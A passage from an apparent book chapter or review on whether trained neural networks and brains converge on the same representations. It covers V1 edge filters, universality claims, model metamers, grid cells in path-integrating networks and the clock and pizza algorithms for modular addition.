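The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, with σ setting the scale. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including log(1 + x²), and got similar results. All of them penalize activity less when it is concentrated in a few units than when it is spread out. For example, with log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the values of S for one unit at 1 and another at 0 add up to log 2, or 0.69, while those for two units at 0.71, which have the same total energy, add up to 0.81.

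The training images were patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, and the patterns began as random values. For each image, the program found the weights that minimized the cost function with the current patterns. After every hundred images, it changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The patterns settled after about 400,000 image presentations, and most of the 192 had become small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and scale.

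Oriented patches can describe an edge with fewer active units than single pixels or long waves can, because an edge changes many pixels along a line at once. A code with one unit per pixel needs a whole row of active units. A code made of waves that span the image patch needs many waves, which have to add up along the edge and cancel out everywhere else. One short striped pattern at the right angle describes most of the edge.

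Principal components analysis, an older method, produces those patch-wide waves. It finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between images, but it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Randomly shifting the waves that make up an image destroys its edges but preserves those correlations, so the method produces patterns that look the same with or without the edges.

Olshausen and Field also trained their program on artificial images. When the images consisted of a few scattered pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they consisted of a few overlapping gratings, it learned gratings. The program finds whatever sparse parts its images are made of, and it finds edges in photographs because photographs are full of them. If there is one good solution here, the images largely determine what it is.

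The learned filters matched V1 neurons only approximately. On average, the filters responded to stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. For V1 neurons, the figures are about 1.5 octaves and 2. The model also left out other properties of these neurons, such as responding more strongly to movement in one direction.

### Several objectives, one kind of filter

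Independent component analysis instead looks for a code in which each unit's activity carries as little information as possible about the others. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published an algorithm for it in 1995, and Olshausen and Field expected that it and several related methods could reach results like theirs. Bell and Sejnowski applied it to natural scenes in 1997 and got edge filters. This isn't very independent confirmation, though, because the two objectives are closely related. As Olshausen and Field point out, their sparseness penalty can be read as an assumption that the units are independent and mostly close to zero.

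Image classification has much less in common with sparse coding. AlexNet, a 2012 network, learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its objective did not reward it for reconstructing the image or for keeping most of its units inactive. Its early filters still became Gabor-like, as *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) illustrates.

The edge detectors in V1 might be there to save energy, to separate independent causes or to help recognise objects. All three hypotheses predict edge detectors, so finding them doesn't show which hypothesis is right. This is good news for engineers, since the filters will appear under almost any sensible objective as long as the training images are natural.

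More precise measurements might distinguish between the hypotheses. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of a deep network trained to classify images predicts V1 activity substantially better than either the Gabor formula or the sparse-coding model. They conclude that V1 is better understood as the front end of a system that has to recognise objects. However, the deep network and the sparse-coding model also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that the training objective explains the better predictions.

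### The universality claim in "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) suggested in *Zoom In* that the similarity between neural networks goes well beyond edges. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are single units or weighted combinations of units that respond to something a person can understand. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which carry out algorithms that a person can read. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

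The researchers' best-studied example was a family of curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. The weights show that simpler curve detectors excite a curve detector when they lie along its curve at the matching angle, and inhibit it when they have the opposite orientation. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this description, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

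Olah and colleagues had less evidence for universality. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained to recognise places. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether these features were typical or exceptional.

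They also explained why a correlation between units in two networks doesn't show that the units detect the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often be active for the same photographs. To show that a circuit is universal, researchers would have to find the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, over several layers of several networks. The large surveys that followed support a limited version of the claim about features, but they don't test the claim about circuits because they compared activity, not weights.

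### Predicting higher visual areas

After V1, the monkey's visual pathway continues through an area called V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects or faces. No short formula describes what these neurons do. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues tried to predict their activity from a network trained only to recognise objects.

Their method has since become standard. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. They use some of the images to fit a linear map, which predicts a neuron's firing from a fixed weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, and then test its predictions on the remaining images. Cao and Yamins say these predictions were at least as good as those of models fitted directly to the neurons. Early layers best predicted early visual areas, and late layers best predicted late ones.

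The trained network predicted the neurons' responses better than untrained networks did, but Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often do substantially better than chance. The architecture and the images account for some of the similarity between network and brain, so only the improvement over the untrained network is evidence that training led to the brain's solution.

Among early networks, those that classified images more accurately also predicted IT better. Cao and Yamins attribute this to the difficulty of the task. If they are right, further progress in image recognition should keep bringing networks closer to the brain. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), however, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that it had stopped doing so. They first looked at 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such predictions.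 On all three sets of IT recordings, the networks that did best on ImageNet predicted the neurons less well than some less accurate networks did.

They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Each image had appeared at many positions relative to the monkey's gaze, so the researchers could map which parts of the image made the neurons fire. The trend was the same, and one network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%. In the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background, which may explain the trend.

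Linsley and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a second training objective, which penalised a network when the parts of the image that affected its answer differed from the parts people had marked as important. Six networks trained this way, with quite different architectures, predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. This suggests that the first objective and the data had diverged from what shapes the monkey's cortex. A network can recognise the objects in ImageNet in many ways, some of which use cues that a monkey ignores.

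The new recordings cover only 14 images per monkey and fewer than a hundred neurons, all in regions that respond strongly to faces, so the Brain-Score results carry more weight. In August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi still described a positive correlation between a network's performance and how well it predicts brain activity, across many networks and several senses. Linsley and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which the overall correlation was 0.92 but weakened among the best networks. Both sides could be right if improving a poor network brings it closer to the brain but improving a decent one does not.

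### Images that fool one network and nobody else

A linear map fitted to photographs can't show how a network responds to other images. A recognition system has to ignore many differences, such as lighting or angle of view, and two systems can agree on every photograph while ignoring different things. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a way to see what a network ignores.

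The word metamer comes from colour research, where it means two physically different lights that look the same. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph caused in one of its layers. They then adjusted random noise until it caused nearly the same activity in that layer. Later layers receive only this activity, so they can't distinguish the two images, and the network gives both the same label. If human vision discarded the same differences, people should still be able to name the object in the generated image.

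People could recognise metamers made from the networks' early layers. For metamers from the last layers of ten standard image networks, people choosing among 16 categories did hardly better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to depend less on texture had the same problem. Two networks for recognising spoken words also produced metamers that people couldn't understand. Most of the first five image networks ranked near the top of Brain-Score at the time, but a network's score there was a poor predictor of whether people could recognise its metamers.

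Other networks usually couldn't recognise these images either, and the metamers that were hardest for people also tended to be hardest for other networks. So each network ignores some differences that are peculiar to it, rather than all of them sharing a single non-human way of seeing. This makes it a case of degeneracy.

Perhaps every person also has such peculiarities. Nobody can check this, because making a metamer requires access to all the activity in a system. Feather and colleagues answer that the peculiarities are at least not inevitable, since changes to a network can reduce them. The most effective change was adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. People and other networks recognised the resulting metamers more easily, although metamers from the late layers of every network remained harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

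### The dimensions that networks share

To measure how much of their representation networks share, Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, split the activity of each layer into dimensions, which are independent patterns of variation across its units. For each dimension, they measured how well a linear map from each of the other networks could predict it, and took the median as its universality score. They also measured how well each dimension could be predicted from the brain activity of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs in a scanner.

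They did this for more than 200,000 dimensions from three sets of networks: 20 that differed only in their random seeds, 19 with different architectures, and 9 with different training tasks. Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures. A small number scored high on both, in late layers as well as early ones. Those in the late layers grouped images by content, such as people, animals, food and sport. Dimensions that matched the brain but appeared only under a particular architecture or task were rare.

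Untrained networks also share dimensions with each other, but those mostly reflect coarse differences in brightness and match the brain much less closely. So agreement between networks is not enough to make a representation brain-like. Chen and Bonner add that one could train any number of networks to count red pixels, and they would all share a useless dimension.

When Chen and Bonner kept only the 5 or 10 most universal dimensions of each trained network, its similarity to the brain hardly changed or rose slightly. Their measure compared how much each pair of images differed in the network's activity and in the brain's. The largest patterns of variation dominate such comparisons, so the result doesn't show that human vision uses only ten dimensions. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* that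 networks whose activity varies along more dimensions tend to predict cortical responses better. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share a code that spreads visual information over a very large number of dimensions.

A metamer reproduces all the activity in the chosen layer, including any shared dimensions, yet other networks fail to recognise it. So a dimension that two networks share on photographs can probably differ between them on more unusual images.

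In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in 162 networks with 22,248 pictures of objects. They described each network by 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54, while independent runs of the same model reached about 0.84. People who looked at the pictures belonging to each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions corresponded to kinds of object. Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the responses of IT neurons in macaques.

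The unshared dimensions also matter. Removing one changed a network's pattern of similarities between images about as much as removing a universal one did. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete".

They also found that a network's universality had no reliable relation to its size or its accuracy on ImageNet, and that no single factor in its design explained it. But their results show that narrow training has an effect. In a set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, networks trained on similar tasks were grouped together, and the groups' average scores were between 0.05 and 0.12. The median for all the networks was 0.22. Within that set, learning to recognise objects and scenes gave the most universal dimensions, and learning to remove noise from images gave the least. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces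 scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Researchers built nearly all the networks in the survey to do things with pictures that people find useful, so the results can't show whether a system with other purposes would arrive at the same dimensions.

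## Grid cells and keeping track of position

A rat in the dark can keep track of where it is by adding up its movements, much as a fly keeps track of its heading by adding up its turns. Biologists call this path integration. At each step, the animal combines its speed and direction with its last estimate of its position, so its brain has to store that estimate in a form it can update with each movement.

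In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues in Norway described neurons that seemed well suited to keeping track of position. They lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Neuroscientists already knew that the hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is at one or a few seemingly random spots in a room. Each of the neurons Hafting's team described fired at many spots, which formed a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor, regardless of the rat's speed or direction. Every spot has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers call the lattice hexagonal and the neurons grid cells.

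Grid cells belong to modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing (the period) and orientation, but each cell's lattice is in a slightly different place, so together they cover the floor. Other modules have larger or smaller periods. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) gives the ratio between successive periods as 1.2 to 1.5, averaging roughly 1.4.

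The leading explanation of how a module tracks position is a two-dimensional version of the ring attractor. A bump of activity moves across a sheet of neurons as the animal moves. Opposite edges of the sheet connect, so the bump returns to its starting point each time the animal covers one period. This model predicted that cells in a module would keep the same relations to each other in every environment, and later recordings confirmed this prediction.

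### Why several grids make an economical code

A single module shows where the animal is within one period of the lattice, but not which period. Several modules with different periods can together determine which period it is in. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, worked out which periods would minimize the number of neurons needed.

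In the simplest version of the argument, the largest period is as wide as the area the animal has to cover, and the largest module narrows the animal's position down to a patch r times narrower. The next module's period must be no wider than that patch. Otherwise, two of its firing spots could fall inside the patch, and the animal couldn't tell which of them it was at. Each period is therefore r times smaller than the one before. To distinguish r × r patches, a module needs a number of neurons proportional to r². With m modules, the finest patch is R = rᵐ times narrower than the whole area, so m = ln R / ln r, and the total number of neurons is proportional to

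m × r² = ln R × r² / ln r

This is smallest when r is the square root of e, about 1.65, however large R is. If R is 100, a code with one neuron per patch needs 10,000 neurons, while nine modules need only about 25. (Real neurons are noisy, so a brain would need several times as many in both cases.)

The same reasoning favours hexagonal lattices. For a given distance between neighbouring firing spots, the repeating tile of a hexagonal lattice has 87% of the area of a square lattice's, so fewer neurons can cover it.

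For realistic neurons, Wei and colleagues predict a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7, which overlaps with the upper part of the measured range. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because the number of neurons needed hardly changes near its minimum. In the formula above, a ratio of 1.4 takes only 7% more neurons than the best ratio and a ratio of 2 only 6% more, though a ratio of 1.2 takes 45% more. Minimizing the number of neurons can explain why the ratios are neither tiny nor huge, but not really why rats have 1.4 rather than 1.8.

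The argument also assumes that the largest period covers the animal's whole range. Fiete, Burak and Brookings had argued in 2008 that grid cells could cover a far larger range, because the combination of positions in several modules repeats only after a long distance. For example, suppose there are three rows of 3, 4 and 5 cells, and the active cell in each row moves along by one at every step, starting again at the end. These 12 cells go through 60 different combinations before repeating. This doesn't require a particular ratio between the periods, but a small error in one module can cause a large error in position. If the row of three slips forward by one cell at position 0, the combination becomes the one for position 40. A brain that uses only some of the combinations can detect and correct such errors.

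Neither argument involves movement, but a lattice also helps with movement. In a lattice, the same step north from any spot where a cell fires always leads to the same next cell. If the cell's firing spots were scattered randomly, that step would have to activate a different cell from each spot.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Biologists have found grid cells in rats, mice, bats and humans, but these are all mammals and may have inherited the cells from a common ancestor. In Cao and Yamins's terms, the trait could be unique or merely contingent. A network that developed grid cells just by learning to navigate would be much better evidence that the task requires them, and in 2018 two groups reported such networks.

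Both groups used recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. The network receives its speed and direction at each time step, and training reduces the error in its estimate of its position. The researchers must choose a training target, which is the form in which the network should output this position.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a standard recurrent network to output the simplest target, the x and y coordinates. (Wei also worked on the economy argument.) Some units developed grid-like firing and others fired in parallel bands, but the grids were often square.

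Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind used an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra machinery for keeping or discarding stored information. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response around one spot. Grid-like units appeared in a separate layer after the recurrent part. During training, the group applied dropout to that layer, switching off a random half of it at any moment. They concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such models, calls these units "somewhat griddy" and repeats a concern that they resemble grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does.

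Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) tried to explain these mixed results in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. In their theory, the network's target is the place cells' activity, which it has to build from a limited number of spatial patterns. The error is smallest with the patterns that account for most of that activity. If the place cells all respond in the same way and cover the floor evenly, these patterns are waves, just as they are when principal components analysis is applied to photographs. How much each wavelength matters depends only on the shape of a place cell's response.

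A plain Gaussian bump consists mostly of long waves, and above all of uniform activity with no wave, so it doesn't lead the network to form a lattice. If a ring of inhibition surrounds the bump, one intermediate wavelength matters most. Waves of that length are equally useful in every direction, so many combinations of them would work. The theory narrows these to one by requiring that activity not be negative. This requirement adds a term to the network's objective that depends on three waves at a time and is zero unless their directions cancel out. The term is zero for two perpendicular waves, which make a square grid, but it favors three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

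The theory doesn't depend on path integration. Sorscher and colleagues obtained grid-like units from a simple network that received no information about speed and only had to reproduce the target. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues had already found that a single-layer network produced hexagonal grids, and even two modules, as long as its weights were non-negative and the place-cell input averaged to zero. A ring of inhibition that balances the central bump of activity makes the average zero.

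### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete then tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated paths through a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture (a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and two related designs), the function that turns a unit's input into its output, the training method, the random seed and the training target. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position estimates were accurate to within 10 centimetres.

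Schaeffer and colleagues report that most of their networks learned to keep track of position, but fewer than 10% of those had possible grid units, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry. Whether grid units appeared depended mainly on the target output the networks were trained to produce.

| Target | What the network had to output | Grid units |
|---|---|---|
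| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar | Distance and direction | None |
| Gaussian | Place cells with plain bumps | None beyond what smoothed noise would give |
| Difference of Gaussians | Each bump minus a wider bump | Very rare, even where theory predicts them |
| Difference of softmaxes | The same, with the two bumps scaled to equal totals | Yes, if the bumps have the right width |

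The 10% depends on how many runs the researchers gave to each target, so it is not the probability that a navigating system will develop grid cells. More runs with x and y coordinates as the target would have lowered it. The researchers also concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which made grid cells more likely.

The last two targets in the table look almost the same, but the difference matters. If two bumps have the same height, the wider one has the larger total, and subtracting it leaves a strong uniform component that swamps the waves. Giving the bumps equal totals cancels that component. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers by Sorscher's group described bumps of equal height, while the code behind them used equal totals. They also tried other heights within the range where the theory predicts lattices. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the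 equal-totals target, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

Where grids did appear, almost every network had only one module, an important difference from the brain, which has several. The module's period grew with the width the researchers had chosen for the simulated place cells, so the period was not a prediction about the brain.

Real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells firing areas with widths from 6 centimetres to a metre, and an average of four areas per cell, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid units disappeared.

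### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results fit their theory, because hexagonal grids appeared where it predicts them and not elsewhere. Their reply is reasonable. The theory had stated conditions on the training target since 2019, so networks trained on coordinates or on bumps of equal height don't refute it. Almost any result in machine learning also depends on getting some settings right.

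However, the reply doesn't show that path integration produces grid cells. Path integration doesn't require place cells with a ring of inhibition. The ring doesn't make the networks more accurate, and real place cells don't have one. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) make this their main objection in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They say they never objected to tuning itself, only to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when the choice of target produced them.

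The two groups also disagree about some results. Sorscher and colleagues reported that grids were robust to the width of the place cells, but they had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. In the rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their own test with widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and networks as large as those in the reply, and found that the grids still depended strongly on the width.

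The reply also included code that produced lattices from plain Gaussian bumps, though the lattices were square. The code used an LSTM with 50% dropout, like Banino's, instead of the simpler networks in the group's earlier papers. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the training method, the lattices disappeared, but the networks still tracked position just as well.

Even under the theory's conditions, the outcome varied with the random seed. Contrary to the theory, requiring non-negative activity increased the scores for square grids as well as hexagonal ones. So the theory explains well how certain targets can lead to hexagonal grids, but it doesn't reliably predict what a trained network will do.

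The later journal version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, still states in its first highlight that recurrent networks trained to path integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. The highlight omits the target, but the short summary beside it mentions the ring of inhibition.

Another argument for these networks is that they predict brain activity. Nayebi and colleagues, including Yamins, reported in 2021 that such networks predicted the activity of neurons in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because the networks had few grid units and only one module. They suspect that networks whose activity varies along more dimensions predict better because a linear map can use those extra dimensions to fit the neurons. Among the architectures they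 compared, higher dimensionality did go with better prediction, as Elmoznino and Bonner found for vision. This correlation doesn't prove their explanation, but a network can clearly score well without having the brain's grid code.

### Deriving grids from stated constraints

If path integration isn't enough to explain hexagonal grids, adding further constraints might be. In *Actionable neural representations*, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) first required that a movement change the code in the same way everywhere. A step north followed by a step south, for example, should restore the original activity wherever the animal starts. If each movement acts on the activity as a fixed linear transformation, every neuron's response has to be a sum of waves across space. They then required non-negative firing, limited total activity and clearly different codes for different places. The best codes under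 these constraints consisted of several modules of hexagonal grids.

Another constraint is conformal isometry, which requires steps of equal length to change the code by equal amounts in every direction. Square and hexagonal grids can both satisfy this for very small steps, but they differ for longer ones. In a code made only of the waves that form the grid, a quarter-wavelength step changes a square code by about 5% more in some directions than in others, compared with about 0.1% for a hexagonal code. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues in which networks trained on plain Gaussian place cells developed lattices with this constraint but not without it. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds the constraint into how the network processes velocity.

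Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others also trained a network without a position target. Their self-supervised training goal applied to the network's own activity. Different routes to the same place should produce the same activity, different places should produce well-separated activity, and the activity for all places together should take up little of the available range. They report that this network developed several modules of grid cells.

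The same lattice can also arise in other ways. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* derives it from a code for sequences of positions along a path, and the smallest version of the code, with seven cells, produces hexagonal firing. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* lets grid cells and place cells develop together, so the place cells don't have to be chosen in advance.

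Such constraints are easier to defend than a ring of inhibition, because one can explain why a good code for position should satisfy them without mentioning grid cells. But the researchers who proposed them already knew that the result should look like grid cells, and several different sets of constraints produce that result, so success with one set doesn't show that the brain uses it. In a comment published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a referee explained that a model could test what grid cells are for if biologists knew the brain's constraints, or test the constraints if they knew what grid cells are for. The network studies have tried to establish both at once.

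Path integration may still be part of the explanation. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, objectives that reward only efficient coding produce hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions, whereas grid cells in a real module share their axes. Adding path integration aligns the axes. Most of these models produce only one module. Multiple modules have appeared only when path integration was combined with an objective that depends nonlinearly on the code.

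Other networks track position without relying on grid cells. The one in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* has none. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* describes a network trained in three environments that did develop hexagonal grid units, but the paper attributes path integration to other units. These results show that a good path integrator doesn't have to have grid cells, though grid cells may still do this job in rats.

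### Bats in flight

All of these derivations assume that the animal moves on a flat surface. When bats crawl on a flat surface, their grid cells fire at spots that form a hexagonal lattice, as in rats. Ginosar and colleagues (2021), in *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded the cells while bats flew around a room. Neighbouring firing spots still tended to be about the same distance apart, but they formed no lattice over longer distances. Another group found that the firing spots were irregularly placed when rats climbed through a three-dimensional frame.

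Geometry may explain part of this. On a plane, the hexagonal lattice is the only densest way to pack equal circles. In three dimensions, infinitely many arrangements of equal spheres share the maximum density, because the layers can be stacked in different orders. So even a brain that packed its firing spots as densely as possible would have no single best arrangement. But the bats' cells didn't use any regular stacking, so their brains don't achieve perfect packing in flight.

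Ginosar and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, in which neighbouring firing spots influence each other's positions. In their model this produces a hexagonal lattice on a surface but only a typical distance between neighbours in three-dimensional space. If they are right, the lattice could be a by-product of a local rule that happens to produce a regular pattern in two dimensions. The lack of a lattice during flight is also a problem for the idea that grid cells exist to make path integration easy, because the same movement no longer leads to the same next cell from every spot.

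### When the target contains the answer

Any network that learns to report its position needs a training target, and every target adds some structure of its own. Cueva and colleagues' heading network still developed a division of labour that its target hadn't specified. But in the grid-cell networks, the target favoured waves of a particular length, and the grids were made up of those waves.

Researchers can check whether grids come from the training target rather than the task by changing the target and keeping the task. Coordinates and varied place cells describe a position just as well as identical place cells with rings of inhibition. Networks trained on these alternative targets stayed accurate but lost their grids, so the grids must have depended on something other than accuracy. Researchers can also keep the target and remove the task. Sorscher and colleagues' network still developed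 grids without velocity signals. A further check is whether anyone would have chosen the same settings without knowing about grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it "highly improbable" that these models would have predicted grid cells.

Any network that reports its position accurately through path integration must represent that position somewhere in its activity, but path integration doesn't determine the form of the representation. A thousand units can encode two coordinates in countless ways, and which way they use depends on factors such as energy use, the number of units and what later stages of processing require. An engineer who wanted an AI system to have a hexagonal code would have to build in constraints that favour it, because training the system to navigate would probably produce some other code that works just as well.

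## How trained networks add numbers

Networks trained on simple arithmetic are small enough that researchers can read almost the whole learned algorithm from their weights. Researchers can therefore check whether two networks take the same steps, whereas studies of vision and navigation mostly compare patterns of activity.

The standard task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus, much as hours wrap around on a clock. If the modulus is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

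### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns each symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings in proportions that depend on the symbols, and an ordinary layer of units processes the mixture. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it had memorised after about 1,400 passes through them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until roughly the ten-thousandth pass, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

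By then the network was treating numbers as angles. Let p be the modulus and k a whole number, called the frequency. The embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). The next layers add the two angles using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

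Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One example is 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 7 from 9, because 9 lies at 462.9 degrees, which is the same position as 102.9.

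At this frequency, the answers 1 and 3 also score fairly high. Other frequencies put the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers score high. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
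| Score at frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency is much less decisive. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores.

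Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing and removing parts of the network. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the network's scores with this sum reduced the error. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made it slightly better.

The networks learned this algorithm partly because training penalised large weights. Without this or a similar penalty, they only memorised the training examples. The waves need smaller weights than a memorised table does, so the penalty gradually moves the network towards them.

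Four more runs with different random seeds produced the same algorithm, but each used three or four frequencies. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five runs. When the modulus is prime, as 113 is, switching from one frequency to another only reorders the numbers around the circle, so no single frequency is better than the rest and the choice is as arbitrary as the choice of numerals in Dennett's example.

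### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found a different algorithm in very similar networks, where they had fixed the attention layer to mix the two embeddings equally. Such a layer can add embeddings but can't multiply them, which the clock's formulas require.

The other algorithm, called the pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 5 and 4, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same sum as before. The midpoint for 1 + 1, which is also 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling that gives 102.9 degrees, the same angle as 462.9 degrees. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line a midpoint is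 nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

Ordinary units can do the doubling. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is always close to cos 2t, and two units that output zero for negative inputs can together compute an absolute value. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which the clock lacks, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 + 4 it is 0.90, but for 3 + 6, which has the same answer, it is only 0.22, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the network can't distinguish the two sums. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that one pizza network got 33% of the sums right when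 restricted to one of its circles and 91% with three.

Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell from a network's outputs which of the two algorithms it uses. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers added a setting that moves attention gradually from fixed (0) to normal (1). Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low values and the clock algorithm at high values, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was higher in wider networks, perhaps because widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but barely improves its attention. Both algorithms reached perfect accuracy, and some networks may combine the two.

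Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed their numbers on circles, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, since the main patterns in the embeddings had to be almost pure waves, but some of the exceptions were clearly different, including one network whose numbers lay along a line. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues' study. The circle is still striking because a standard theory of classifiers predicts that a network with 59 possible answers will spread them over 58 dimensions, not two.

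### From addition to reordering

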